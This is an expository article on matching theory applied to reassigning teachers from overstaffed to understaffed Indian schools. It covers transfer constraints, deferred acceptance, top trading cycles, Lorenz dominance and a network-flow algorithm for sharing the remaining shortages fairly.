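# Strategy-proof reassignment of people between institutions with surpluses and shortages

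## People, posts, surpluses and shortages

A reassignment problem is the task of moving people who already hold posts to other posts in the same system. School districts, hospital networks and civil services face it when some of their institutions have more staff than they need and others have too few. Economists treat it as a branch of matching theory, which studies how to pair people with places without using prices. The problem is difficult partly because people come in whole numbers and partly because the organizers lack information. An education office can count its teachers and pupils, but only the teachers know which schools they would move to, and they may have reasons to answer untruthfully.

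A surplus institution has more staff than its target, and its surplus is the number of people it can release. A shortage institution has fewer staff than its target, and its shortage is the number missing. The status quo is the assignment before anyone moves.

### Teachers in the wrong schools

The Schedule of India's *Right of Children to Free and Compulsory Education Act, 2009* sets a target number of teachers for every elementary school. For classes one to five, the target is two teachers for up to 60 children, three for 61 to 90 and four for 91 to 120. Above 200 children, there may be no more than 40 pupils per teacher. So a school with 55 children and four teachers has a surplus of two, and a school with 100 children and one teacher has a shortage of three. Section 25 of the Act gave governments three years to meet the ratio in every school.

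Rule 22 of the Government of India's *Right of Children to Free and Compulsory Education Rules, 2010* requires the authorities to publish each school's sanctioned number of teachers and then, within three months, "redeploy teachers of schools having strength in excess of the sanctioned strength". The Rules also require equal pay for teachers with similar qualifications, work and experience, so an authority has little room to offer more for unpopular posts.

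The imbalance is still large. *Beyond the Numbers* (2026), a briefing from the government's Press Information Bureau, puts the national ratio for 2025–26 at 24 pupils per teacher, below the recommended maximum of 30. It also counts 100,843 schools with a single teacher and 5,663 with no pupils. West Bengal has 4,133 of the empty schools, and Roy Choudhury (2026), in *West Bengal frames teacher transfer policy*, reports that 19,502 teachers hold posts in them. The state's 6,769 single-teacher schools have about 34 children each, and the Schedule would give a primary school of that size two teachers. The empty schools have almost three times as many teachers as would be needed to give each of these schools a second one, but this comparison ignores subjects, distance and whether anyone is willing to move.

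These surpluses keep reappearing. When a school loses pupils, its target falls the next year, but its staff stays the same unless someone moves. Enrolment in government schools fell from 127.5 million to 118.9 million in two years, according to Careers360's *UDISE 2025-26 Report* (2026). The two-teacher minimum also keeps teachers in small schools. According to IDR's *Addressing teacher shortage in government schools*, a quarter of India's schools have fewer than 30 pupils and two teachers. The article also blames political interference in postings, which is one argument for moving people by a published rule rather than case by case.

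### The transfer model

Mishra, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher transfers*, modelled the Indian duty mathematically. (They cite the duty as section 22 of the Act, but that section is about school development plans.) They note that the model also fits doctors in public hospitals and workers in a firm's departments.

The model has a set of surplus schools and a set of shortage schools. Each surplus school s has a surplus α(s), and each shortage school d has a shortage β(d); both are positive whole numbers. Every teacher t in a surplus school has a present school, O(t), and an acceptable set, A(t), which contains the shortage schools she would rather work in than stay where she is. Teachers in shortage schools do not move at all. A transfer assigns each teacher t to a school σ(t), subject to three constraints:

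1. No teacher goes to a school she finds unacceptable: σ(t) is either in A(t) or equal to O(t).
2. No surplus school falls into shortage: at most α(s) teachers leave school s.
3. No shortage school rises into surplus: at most β(d) teachers arrive at school d.

The first constraint protects the teachers, who can always stay where they are. The second protects the surplus schools and their pupils, who would otherwise be made worse off for someone else's benefit. This assumes that a school loses nothing when it gives up a teacher above its target, which a head teacher might well dispute. Mishra and colleagues describe the third as a fairness requirement. The natural reading is that it protects the other shortage schools, on the principle that no school should get a teacher beyond its target while a neighbour is still below its own. It does not protect the receiving school, which an extra teacher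 would not harm. Shortage schools need no protection against losing teachers, since none of their teachers can leave.

Actual policies do not always respect the first constraint. Under West Bengal's new procedure, as Roy Choudhury describes it, a teacher selected for transfer may name three schools with shortages. If none of the three can take her, the authorities may post her to any other school on their list, and their decision is final. Within an overstaffed school, the youngest teacher usually goes first, although senior teachers may volunteer. In the model, by contrast, any teacher at a surplus school may be among those who go, provided that she accepts the destination and the school stays at or above its target.

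An acceptable set can describe what a person wants or what she is qualified to do. For example, a primary teacher may accept only schools with primary vacancies because she is qualified to teach only there. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but an office can check a teacher's certificate, while it has to take her word for what commute she could bear.

The smallest useful example from Mishra and colleagues has two surplus schools and three shortage schools. School s1 employs teacher t1, and school s2 employs t2 and t3, counting only the teachers who might move. Each of the two schools can release one teacher. The shortages at d1, d2 and d3 are 1, 3 and 2. Teachers t1 and t2 both accept d1 and d2 but not d3; t3 accepts all three. Some of the possible assignments look like this:

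| Who moves where | Shortages at d1, d2, d3 afterwards | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 1, 3, 2 | Yes |
| t1 to d1, t2 to d2 | 0, 2, 2 | Yes |
| t1 to d2, t2 to d2 | 1, 1, 2 | Yes |
| t1 to d2, t3 to d3 | 1, 2, 1 | Yes |
| t1 to d3 | – | No: t1 does not accept d3 |
| t1 to d1, t3 to d1 | – | No: d1 is short of only one teacher |
| t1 to d2, t2 to d2, t3 to d3 | – | No: s2 can release only one teacher |

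There are 16 feasible transfers, counting the one in which nobody moves. Eight of them move two people, the most the two surplus schools can release, and each cuts the total shortage from six to four. They differ in where the remaining four vacancies are. The transfer in the last row of the table would have left one vacancy at each shortage school, a clear improvement, but it would have taken both t2 and t3 out of s2.

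The ban on moves between surplus schools can also leave vacancies unfilled. Suppose that surplus schools A and B can each release one teacher, and school C is short of two. Two teachers at B are willing to move to C, while one teacher at A is willing to move only to B. In the basic model, one teacher moves from B to C and one vacancy remains. If the teacher at A can move to B, both of the willing teachers at B can move to C and fill its vacancies. Mishra and colleagues show that their main results still hold when such moves are possible, and also when teachers have different subjects, so that one school can have too many chemistry teachers and too few physics teachers.

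### What people want, and what a rule should guarantee

Judging whether a rule treats people well requires an assumption about what they want. Mishra and colleagues assume trichotomous preferences, which have three levels. A teacher likes all the schools in her acceptable set equally, her present school less, and every other shortage school less still. This is a strong assumption, because someone who would accept a school ten minutes away and another an hour away is unlikely to be indifferent between them. Much of the rest of matching theory assumes strict preferences, in which each person ranks all posts from best to worst without ties. Strict preferences carry more information but also give people more ways to misreport what they want.

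A rule, or mechanism, takes people's reports and returns an assignment. It satisfies individual rationality if no person or institution ends up worse off than under the status quo. In the transfer model, the first constraint is individual rationality for teachers, and the second is individual rationality for surplus schools, where a school counts as worse off only if it falls below its target.

An assignment is Pareto efficient if no other feasible assignment makes someone better off and no one worse off. In the three-school example, moving t1 to d1 and leaving everyone else in place is not Pareto efficient, because t2 could also move to d2 and no one would be worse off. Moving t1 to d1 and t2 to d2 is efficient. Moving both of them to d2 is also efficient, because filling the vacancy at d1 would then leave d2 with one teacher fewer, and letting t3 move would require keeping t2 in place.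 Pareto efficiency therefore doesn't determine whether shortages of 0, 2, 2 are better than shortages of 1, 1, 2. To choose between them, Mishra and colleagues use Lorenz dominance, a standard for sharing the remaining shortages as evenly as possible.

A mechanism is strategy-proof if no person can get a better post by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report. With trichotomous preferences, a teacher who moves to an acceptable school already has the best she can get. Strategy-proofness therefore requires only that a teacher who reports truthfully and stays at her current school could not have moved to a school she finds acceptable by reporting a false list.

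Sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose that when a school can release only one of several volunteers, the office picks the one with the shortest list, on the grounds that flexible people will find something later. In the example, t2 lists two schools and t3 lists three, so t2 goes. If t3 pretends to accept only d2, she has the shorter list and moves to a school she likes. If t2 also shortened her list, the office would be choosing between two false lists. West Bengal's three-school limit may create a similar temptation: a teacher who expects her favourites to fill up has reason to name a safer school, because she would otherwise get a posting she did not ask for. Once people report this way, the office no longer knows which moves they would really accept, so it cannot count the feasible transfers or tell whether it has respected the first constraint.

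### Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles

Much of what economists know about strategy-proof assignment comes from two procedures for strict preferences. An example shows how each works and where they differ. Asha holds post a, Bala holds post b and Chitra holds post c. Each post also has a priority order, which might come from seniority or from a rule that favours the current holder.

| Person | Ranking of posts | | Post | Priority order |
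|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | b, a, c | | a | Asha, Chitra, Bala |
| Bala | a, b, c | | b | Bala, Asha, Chitra |
| Chitra | a, b, c | | c | Chitra, Asha, Bala |

Deferred acceptance (DA) comes from Gale and Shapley, in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013). People apply in order of preference, and at each post the applicant with the highest priority gets a provisional hold, which she loses if someone with higher priority applies later. It runs as follows:

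1. Asha applies to b. Bala and Chitra both apply to a, where Chitra has the higher priority, so Bala drops out.
2. Bala applies to b and displaces Asha.
3. Asha applies to a and displaces Chitra.
4. Chitra applies to b, where Bala has the higher priority, and fails.
5. Chitra applies to c. Nobody else wants it, and the procedure stops.

Everybody is back where she started. Nobody has justified envy, which means preferring someone else's post to your own and having higher priority for it than she does. Chitra, for instance, would prefer post a, but Asha has higher priority for it. The outcome is still wasteful, because Asha and Bala would both gain from swapping posts.

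The tutorial *Deferred acceptance* explains that applicants cannot gain by lying about their rankings. An applicant who loses her first choice has the same claim to her second as if she had applied there first. The side receiving applications may be able to gain by lying, unless its priorities come from public facts such as length of service, which nobody on that side can misreport. Which side applies can also matter a great deal. In an example with five men and four women in the lecture notes *Two Sided Matching Theory* (2025), one man gets his first choice when the men propose and his last when the women do.

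Top trading cycles (TTC) starts from what people already hold. Sönmez and Ünver (2020) trace the underlying model, in which each person owns one house and may exchange it, to 1974 work by Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf, who credited the procedure to David Gale. Each person points to the holder of the post she wants most. Because there are finitely many people, at least one cycle must form. Everyone in a cycle takes the post held by the person she points to and leaves the procedure. The others then repeat the process with the remaining posts.

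1. Asha points to Bala, Bala points to Asha, and Chitra points to Asha. Asha and Bala form a cycle, swap posts and leave.
2. Only Chitra and post c remain. She points to herself and keeps it.

This outcome is Pareto efficient and individually rational, since a person can always point to herself once everything she prefers has gone. TTC is also strategy-proof, because anyone whose pointing leads to a given person, directly or through a chain, keeps pointing that way until that person leaves, so she loses nothing by trying for her favourite first. But Chitra now has justified envy, because she wants post a, which Bala has, and she comes before Bala in its priority order. No assignment in this example avoids both defects, because respecting the priorities would prevent Asha and Bala from swapping.

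Neither procedure solves the transfer problem without modification. Each trade in TTC fills every post that someone vacates, so every institution ends with as many people as it had at the start. TTC therefore works for people who want to exchange places, but it cannot fill an empty post, because that post has no holder to point to another one. DA can fill empty posts, but it cannot stop too many people from leaving the same institution.

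### The limit on releases

That last difficulty is not specific to DA. Ordinary one-to-one matching pairs each person with at most one place and each place with at most one person, and any set of acceptable pairs that obeys those two limits is feasible. In the three-school example, we can split the shortages into six single places, with one at d1, three at d2 and two at d3, and draw a line from each teacher to every place she accepts. This choice of lines enforces the first constraint of the transfer model, and the single places enforce the third.

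A one-to-one matching between teachers and places cannot enforce the second constraint. Moving t2 alone to d2 is feasible, and so is moving t3 alone to d3, so there must be a line between t2 and a place at d2 and another between t3 and a place at d3. The two lines share no teacher or place, so a matching can contain both, and s2 then loses two teachers when it can spare only one. Deleting either line would forbid a move that the model allows. DA fails in the same way if t2 applies to d2 and t3 to d3, because the two teachers never compete for a place and the procedure has no other way to stop one of them from moving.

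Matching releases instead of teachers gets the numbers right when a school has a surplus of one, but it can fail when the surplus is two. With a surplus of one, school s2 has one release, with a line to every place that t2 or t3 would accept. Suppose s2 also had a third teacher, who accepts only d1, and could release two people. Matching releases would then permit two moves from s2 to d3, although t3 is the only one of the three teachers who would go there.

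In effect, the limit on departures sets a minimum number of teachers who must stay, whereas ordinary matching has maximum capacities but no minimums. Mishra and colleagues keep the individual teachers in the model and let at most α(s) of them leave each surplus school s. Whether t3 can move to d3 then depends on whether t2 is moving to d2, even though they are not competing for the same job.

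## Measuring how fairly shortages are shared

Pareto efficiency does not rank shortages of 0, 2, 2 against 1, 1, 2 in the three-school example, so an authority needs another way to compare them. Mishra and colleagues assume that the authority judges a transfer only by the shortage vector, the list of shortages left at each shortage school once everyone has moved. People can still disagree about what makes one list better than another.

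### Three aims that can conflict

A utilitarian planner wants the smallest total shortage. Each teacher who moves fills one vacancy, so this planner moves as many teachers as possible. An egalitarian planner first makes the largest remaining shortage at any school as small as possible, then does the same for the second largest without letting the largest rise, and so on.

A planner assigns a penalty g(x) to a school that is short of x teachers and minimises the total penalty across all schools. She assumes that g is increasing and convex, so each additional missing teacher adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. If g(x) = x², the first missing teacher adds 1, the second 3 and the third 5. Shortages of 3 and 0 at two schools then give a total penalty of 9, compared with 5 for shortages of 2 and 1.

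Mishra and colleagues give a small example in which these planners disagree. In it, the remaining shortages x and y at two schools can be any non-negative whole numbers for which 2x + y is at least 30.

| Aim | Choice of (x, y) | Total | Largest | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | (15, 0) | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| Worst shortage first | (10, 10) | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Smallest sum of squares | (12, 6) | 18 | 12 | 180 |

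The utilitarian planner leaves all 15 vacancies at one school, because removing one of them would create two at the other. The egalitarian planner accepts five more vacancies overall so that neither school has more than ten. This two-for-one constraint cannot arise in a transfer problem, where redirecting a teacher removes one vacancy and creates one elsewhere. But the example shows that the two planners' aims can conflict.

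### Lorenz dominance

Lorenz dominance is a comparison on which all three planners can agree. Take two shortage vectors and sort each from largest to smallest, so that x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ and y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ … ≥ yₙ, where n is the number of shortage schools. Then x Lorenz dominates y if

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ ≤ y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ for every k from 1 to n.

A feasible vector is Lorenz dominant if it dominates every other feasible vector. Mathematicians call this relation weak majorization, or majorization when the two vectors have equal totals.

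In the three-school example, the eight transfers that move two teachers lead to four different vectors:

| Shortages at d1, d2, d3 | Transfers leading there | Largest | Two largest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 3, 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The vectors (1, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 2) have the same total and the same largest shortage, but the two largest shortages add up to 3 in the first and 4 in the second, so (1, 1, 2) dominates. It also dominates every vector the authority could achieve by moving at most one teacher. The vector (1, 2, 1) is just as good because it is identical to (1, 1, 2) once sorted.

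The comparison concerns how many teachers each school still lacks, not how many it receives. School d1 gets nobody under (1, 1, 2) because it was short of only one teacher to begin with. Mishra and colleagues point out that if d1 were short of five, both teachers would go there, leaving shortages of 3, 3 and 2.

When two vectors have the same total, dominance can be described with "Robin Hood" operations, which take from a larger entry and give to a smaller one. One vector majorizes another in the sense used here, meaning it is more even, exactly when a finite series of these operations turns the other into it. Frank and Murota (2018) list this condition among several equivalent ones in *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II*. For example, if t1 goes to d1 and t2 to d2, the vacancies are (0, 2, 2). Sending t1 to d2 instead shifts one vacancy from d2 to d1 and gives (1, 1, 2), so a single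 operation is enough.

The main reason to use Lorenz dominance is a theorem that G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya published in 1929. It states that x dominates y if and only if

g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ) ≤ g(y₁) + … + g(yₙ)

for every continuous, increasing, convex function g. An authority with a dominant vector therefore doesn't have to estimate how much worse a third missing teacher is than a second. As long as the harm per missing teacher never falls as the shortage grows, the answer is the same.

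A simpler family of costs explains why this works. For a threshold c, count only the part of each school's shortage that exceeds c, and add up these excesses. Schoot Uiterkamp (2023), in *A characterization of simultaneous optimization, majorization, and (bi)submodular polyhedra*, includes this test among the equivalent forms of dominance. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that x dominates y, and that k schools have shortages above c under x. The total excess under x is the sum of its k largest shortages minus kc.
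2. By dominance, this is no more than the sum of the k largest shortages under y minus kc.
3. That number is no more than the total excess under y, which counts shortages below c as zero instead of letting them reduce the sum.
4. On whole numbers, every increasing convex cost is a constant plus a positive mixture of these excesses. For example, x² is the excess over 0, plus twice the excess over 1, plus twice the excess over 2, and so on. So x costs no more than y under any of them.

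In the other direction, setting c equal to the k-th largest shortage under y recovers the inequality for the k largest.

A dominant vector satisfies all three planners. The inequality for k = n shows that it has the smallest total, and the theorem covers convex costs. For the egalitarian planner, Frank and Murota compare the two sorted lists at the first place where they differ. The sums before that place are equal, so the dominant list must have the smaller number there.

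Moving the most teachers does not guarantee a dominant vector, since a utilitarian planner would be equally happy with (0, 2, 2). But if a dominant vector exists, reducing the worst shortage first will find one, and so will minimising the sum of squares. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations for Matroid Rank Valuations* (Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar pattern in a related problem, where an authority hands out indivisible goods and one more item is worth either one unit or nothing to its recipient. Among the allocations with the highest total value, minimising any symmetric, strictly convex function leads to the worst-first solution. *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2021) shows that the Lorenz dominant allocations in that problem also maximise the product of the recipients' utilities.

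### When no vector is dominant

Lorenz dominance does not rank every pair of vectors. In the example with 2x + y ≥ 30, a dominant vector would need a largest shortage of at most 10 and a total of at most 15, but no feasible vector meets both limits.

The problem remains even when the totals are equal. Adding one to every number in an example from Frank and Murota gives the vectors (3, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 2, 2). Adding the largest shortages first, the running sums are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 2, 4, 6, 6, so neither vector dominates. Both have a sum of squares of 12, but other convex measures rank them differently. A planner who cubes the shortages prefers (2, 0, 2, 2), because its cubes sum to 24 rather than 30. A planner who thinks any school can cope with one vacancy, and so counts only the missing teachers beyond the first at each school, prefers (3, 1, 1, 1), because its count is 2 rather than 3.

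Schoot Uiterkamp observes that most optimisation problems have no solution that is best for a whole class of objective functions. The transfer problem is an exception. Mishra and colleagues prove that it always has a Lorenz dominant vector, even when the vector's entries must be whole numbers.

### What the criterion leaves out

All of this assumes that the harm is convex, which may be wrong. Suppose an inspector counts the schools that meet their target, a natural measure when the law requires every school to meet it. Under (0, 2, 2) one school does, and under (1, 1, 2) none do. This measure assigns a harm of 1 to any shortage, so only the first missing teacher at each school matters. That harm is not convex, and it gives the inspector a coherent reason to reject the dominant vector, (1, 1, 2).

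I think few people would defend the way the criterion treats size.

This criterion is based on the number of missing teachers, without adjusting for how many a school should have, so a shortage of two counts the same in a school with four teaching posts as in one with forty. Suppose the small school lacks two teachers, the large one lacks three, and one teacher is willing to go to either. Sending her to the large school leaves shortages of 2 and 2, which dominate the 1 and 3 left by sending her to the small one. The large school then has 38 of its 40 teachers, while the small school still has half its posts empty. Schools that have one teacher but should have two also fare badly, because each has a shortage of only one.

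The criterion also measures little about how the teachers fare. Haryana's transfer policy, which Mishra and colleagues took as a model, aims to "optimise job satisfaction amongst its employees" as well as to distribute teachers equitably. A dominant transfer partly serves the first aim, because it moves as many people as possible and everyone who moves goes to a school she prefers to her own. But the size of each teacher's gain does not affect the choice. If moving would save t2 two hours of travel a day and t3 ten minutes, the shortages give no reason to choose t2.

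They also don't determine whether t2 or t3 should move. Three transfers in the example are dominant, and all of them send t1 to d2. The first also sends t2 to d2, the second also sends t3 to d2, and the third sends t3 to d3. (Mishra and colleagues describe all three as reaching (1, 1, 2), but the third leaves (1, 2, 1), the same numbers in a different order.) The authority needs a separate tie-breaking rule, such as seniority, to decide between t2 and t3 and between helping d2 and helping d3. Counting people also gives a novice and a veteran equal weight, so some researchers use measures based on experience instead.

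### Weighting shortages by size

The obvious way to adjust for school size is to divide each school's shortage by its target. If school i has a target of aᵢ teachers and is short by xᵢ, its missing share is xᵢ/aᵢ. A planner can then minimise the sum of aᵢ·φ(xᵢ/aᵢ), where φ is a convex penalty on the missing share and the factor aᵢ weights each school by its size.

This would work very well if teachers were divisible. Schoot Uiterkamp shows that when the constraints have the structure found in the transfer problem, one vector minimises every increasing convex cost of this form, whatever the sizes. In *Decreasing Minimization on Base-Polyhedra*, Frank and Murota (2022) add that reducing the worst weighted shortage first gives the same answer as minimising the weighted sum of squares.

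With whole people, the guarantee fails. Schoot Uiterkamp's whole-number result covers only equal weights, and an example from Frank and Murota shows one way the guarantee can fail when weights differ. In a version with schools, one school has a target of four teachers and the other a target of two, and the authority can divide two remaining vacancies between them freely. Leaving both at the larger school gives missing shares of 50% and 0%, while leaving one at each gives 25% and 50%. The worst share is 50% either way, so a worst-first planner compares the other share and leaves both vacancies at the larger school, where the other share is 0% rather than 25%. A planner who minimises the weighted sum of squares leaves one vacancy at each school, because that gives 0.75 rather than 1.

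Different convex cost functions can also rank the same allocations differently. Suppose the targets are eight and two, and three vacancies remain. Leaving all three at the larger school gives missing shares of 37.5% and 0%, while leaving two there and one at the smaller school gives 25% and 50%. The weighted sum of squares is lower for the second option, at 1 against 1.125. A planner who counts only the part of a missing share above 40% would prefer the first. An authority that weights shortages by size must therefore choose a particular cost function, a judgement it could avoid when using Lorenz dominance.

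Weighting what recipients get can have odd effects. *A General Framework for Fair Allocation under Matroid Rank Valuations* (2022) considers a worst-first rule that divides each recipient's utility by her entitlement. If two people want a single item, one of them gets nothing either way, so the rule compares the ratio each would have if she received it. That ratio is higher for the person with the smaller entitlement, so she gets the item. This effect occurs only when there are fewer items than recipients.

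An authority that commits to one function can keep several good properties, at least in the goods problem. Suksompong and Teh (2023), in *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations*, study recipients with unequal entitlements, such as schools of different sizes. They maximise a weighted sum of a concave function of each recipient's utility, breaking ties in a fixed order. Different concave functions can give different allocations, but each rule is quick to compute, an extra item never leaves any recipient worse off, and no group of recipients can gain by misreporting together. In their model the recipients make the reports, whereas in the transfer problem the teachers do. Their weights also apply to what a school receives, not to what it still lacks, so the theorem does not carry over directly to weighted shortages.

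## The fairest split if people could be divided

Mishra and colleagues find their dominant whole-number vector in two stages. They first look for the fairest vector if teachers could be divided, so that half of a teacher could move while the other half stayed. They then round that vector to whole numbers. The first stage uses the theory of network flows, which deals with problems such as sending freight over railway lines of limited capacity.

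### Transfers as a flow

A flow network consists of points, called nodes, and one-way links between them. Each link has a capacity, the most flow it can carry. The flow starts at a node called the source and ends at one or more nodes called sinks. At every other node, the flow out must equal the flow in. A maximum flow brings as much as possible to the sinks.

In the network that Mishra and colleagues build, the flow consists of teachers, and the shortage schools are the sinks:

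| Part of the network | Capacity | What the capacity enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Link from the source to surplus school s | α(s) | s releases no more than its surplus |
| Link from s to each of its teachers | 1 | Each teacher moves at most once |
| Link from teacher t to each school in A(t) | 1 | Teachers go only to acceptable schools |
| Shortage school d | β(d) | d receives no more than it lacks |

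Each whole-number flow through this network corresponds to exactly one transfer, and vice versa. The first row imposes a shared limit that one-to-one matching could not. In the three-school example, t2 and t3 must share the link from the source to s2, which has a capacity of one.

The standard way to find a maximum flow is to start with any flow and look for a route along which more can travel. The route may run backwards along a link that is already in use, which cancels some of the flow there. Suppose the authority wants to bring as many teachers as possible to d1 and d3, and begins by moving t2 to d1. That fills d1, and t1 doesn't accept d3. But a route still runs from the source through s1 and t1 to d1, backwards to t2 and s2, then forwards to t3 and d3. Following it, t1 takes the place at d1, t2 stays at s2, and t3 uses the release at s2 to move to d3.

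When no such route remains, the flow is a maximum, limited by a bottleneck called a cut. A cut is a set of links whose removal would separate the source from the sinks, and no flow can exceed its total capacity. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, which *Egalitarian Resource Sharing Over Multiple Rounds* (2021) uses to share resources fairly, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Here the two links leaving the source form a cut of capacity two, so at most two teachers can reach d1 and d3.

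### The shortage a group cannot avoid

For any group B of shortage schools, let v(B) be the largest number of teachers that could reach the group if the authority cared about no other school. Let β(B) be the number of teachers the group lacks at the start. The difference

w(B) = β(B) − v(B)

is the shortage that the group cannot avoid, however the authority arranges the transfer. For the three-school example, the values are:

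| Group B | β(B) | v(B) | w(B) | w(B) per school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| d3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d1, d2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| d1, d3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| d2, d3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3/2 |
| d1, d2, d3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4/3 |

School d3 can get only one teacher, because only t3 accepts it. Every larger group of schools can get two, which is all the surplus schools can release.

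The authority needs only these seven numbers to account for the teachers' acceptable sets and the limits on releases. Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1974 that, with divisible teachers, a shortage vector h is achievable exactly when every group bears at least its unavoidable shortage. This means h(B) ≥ w(B) for every group B, where h(B) is the sum of the shortages in the group. The result also requires that no school end with a larger shortage than it had at the start, a condition that Mishra and colleagues omit when they state it. Without this condition, shortages of 10, 10 and 10 would pass the test.

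The condition must be checked for groups of schools as well as for single schools. Shortages of 0, 1 and 1 satisfy it for each single school, but d2 and d3 would then have two vacancies between them, and the table shows that they must have at least three.

One direction of Megiddo's result is immediate, since no transfer can reduce a group's shortage below its unavoidable level. For the other direction, we set each school's capacity to the number of teachers it is supposed to receive. If the maximum flow is less than the total of these numbers, some cut is smaller than that total and prevents some group of schools B from receiving its planned number of teachers. But then the plan gives B more than v(B) teachers, leaving it with a shortage of less than w(B).

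The function w is also supermodular, and the rest of the method depends on this property. Supermodular means that adding a school to a group increases w by at least as much as adding the same school to a smaller group inside it. Adding d3 to d1 raises the unavoidable shortage by one, from 0 to 1, while adding it to d1 and d2 together raises it by two, from 2 to 4. The increases differ because the schools compete for the same teachers. When d3 joins d1 alone, it adds two vacancies but also makes t3 available as an extra teacher. When d2 is already in the group, the group can use both releases without d3, so d3 adds two vacancies and no teachers.

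The same thing happens in every transfer network. Take a group A inside a larger group B, and a school d outside both. Start with a flow that brings as many teachers as possible to A, then add improving routes until B and d together receive as many as they can. These routes may change which teachers go to A, but they never need to reduce the number arriving there. The resulting flow brings v(A) teachers to A and v(B ∪ {d}) to B and d. In that same flow, A and d together receive at most v(A ∪ {d}), and B receives at most v(B). Adding these up gives

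v(A) + v(B ∪ {d}) ≤ v(A ∪ {d}) + v(B).

So d brings no more extra teachers to the large group than to the small one, although it brings the same number of vacancies to both.

### Finding the fairest vector

If a group has an unavoidable shortage of w(B), at least one of its schools must be short by w(B)/|B| or more, where |B| is the number of schools in the group. The group with the highest average therefore sets a lower limit on the largest shortage anywhere. The algorithm, which Mishra and colleagues credit to Megiddo and to Dutta and Ray, gives every school in that group exactly the average and then deals with the others:

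1. Find the group with the highest unavoidable shortage per school. Set the shortage of each of its members at that average.
2. Let F be the set of schools whose shortages are now fixed. For each group B of the remaining schools, calculate the extra unavoidable shortage per school, [w(F ∪ B) − w(F)]/|B|. Find the group for which this is highest and set its members' shortages at that level.
3. Add the group to F and repeat the second step until no schools remain.

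In the three-school example, the highest average in the table is 3/2, for d2 and d3 together, so each of them gets a shortage of 3/2. Adding the remaining school, d1, raises the unavoidable shortage from 3 to 4, so d1 gets a shortage of 1. The fairest split is (1, 3/2, 3/2).

The authority could produce this vector by sending t1 to d2, half of t2 to d2 and half of t3 to d3. School s2 then releases two halves, or one teacher in total. Nothing goes to d1, since any fraction of a teacher sent there would have to come from d2 or d3. The largest shortage is 3/2, the two largest add up to 3, and all three add up to 4. For the best whole-number vector, (1, 1, 2), these figures are 2, 3 and 4, so dividing the teachers improves only the largest shortage.

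If d1 has a shortage of five instead of one, the algorithm meets a tie. The unavoidable shortage is 3 for d1 alone and 6 for d1 and d2 together, so both groups average 3 per school. Dutta and Ray choose the largest tied group, while Mishra and colleagues allow any choice. Starting with d1 alone sets its shortage at 3, and d2 also gets 3 in the next round because including it raises the unavoidable shortage from 3 to 6. Starting with both schools gives the same result in one round. School d3 then gets 2, so the final split is (3, 3, 2), which happens to need no fractions.

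### Why the answer is achievable and dominant

The levels cannot rise from one round to the next. If the second group had a higher level than the first, the two groups together would have had a higher average than the first alone, and the first round would have selected them.

To show that the vector is achievable, we can split any group B into parts by the round in which the algorithm fixed each school's shortage. In each round, the algorithm could have chosen just that round's part of B, but it chose a group with at least as high an average. The part's total shortage is therefore at least the extra unavoidable shortage it would have added to the schools fixed earlier. By supermodularity, this is at least what the part would have added to the earlier parts of B alone. Summing over the rounds, B's total shortage is at least w(B). No school ends with more vacancies than it had at the start.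 When the algorithm fixes the shortage of school d, all the fixed schools together have exactly their unavoidable shortage, and those other than d have at least theirs. So d's shortage is at most the difference, which cannot exceed β(d).

Dominance follows from comparing running totals of the shortages, added from largest to smallest. After each complete round, the algorithm's total is exactly w(F). No achievable vector has a smaller total for the same schools, so the same number of its largest shortages, wherever they are, must add up to at least w(F). Within a round, the algorithm's shortages are all equal, so its running total rises in a straight line. Any other achievable vector's running total is on or above that line at both ends of the round. It is also on or above the line in between, because its shortages are added in decreasing order and its total therefore rises more and more slowly.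 The algorithm's vector is therefore Lorenz dominant among all achievable vectors, including those that move fewer teachers than they could.

The fairest split of the shortages is also unique. *Decreasing Minimization on M-convex Sets* (Frank and Murota, 2020) credits Satoru Fujishige with showing in 1980 that problems with this structure have only one worst-first solution when fractions are possible, and that this solution is also the only vector with the smallest sum of squares. When teachers could not be divided, the authority had to choose whether to leave the second vacancy at d2 or d3. Dividing teachers removes that choice, but the authority must still choose between t2 and t3, because keeping t2 at s2 and sending half of t3 to each of d2 and d3 produces the same shortages.

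### From sharing income to sharing vacancies

Dutta and Ray (1989) arrived at the algorithm through a question about income in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*. They asked how equally people who believe in equality but act selfishly could share what they earn together without some of them leaving. In cooperative game theory, a group's worth is what it could earn alone, and the core is the set of divisions of the total that give every group at least its worth.

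One application is a firm owned by its workers. Suppose three workers can produce 14, 10 and 7, and running a firm costs 6, however many people work there. Together they have 25 to share. Equal shares would give each of them 25/3, but the first two could leave, set up their own firm and keep 18 between them instead of 50/3. These two form the group with the highest worth per member, at 9 each, and the third worker adds 7, so the algorithm gives them 9, 9 and 7. Under the Shapley value, a well-known alternative that other economists have recommended as equitable, each worker would pay a third of the cost, leaving them with 12, 8 and 5.

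Dutta and Ray treated a group's threat to leave as credible only if the group would divide its own income by the same egalitarian principle. This is stricter than the core's requirement, because a group cannot tempt its members with a division it would never adopt. They proved that any game then has at most one egalitarian allocation. If the game is convex, meaning that its worth function is supermodular, this allocation exists, belongs to the core and Lorenz dominates every other allocation in the core.

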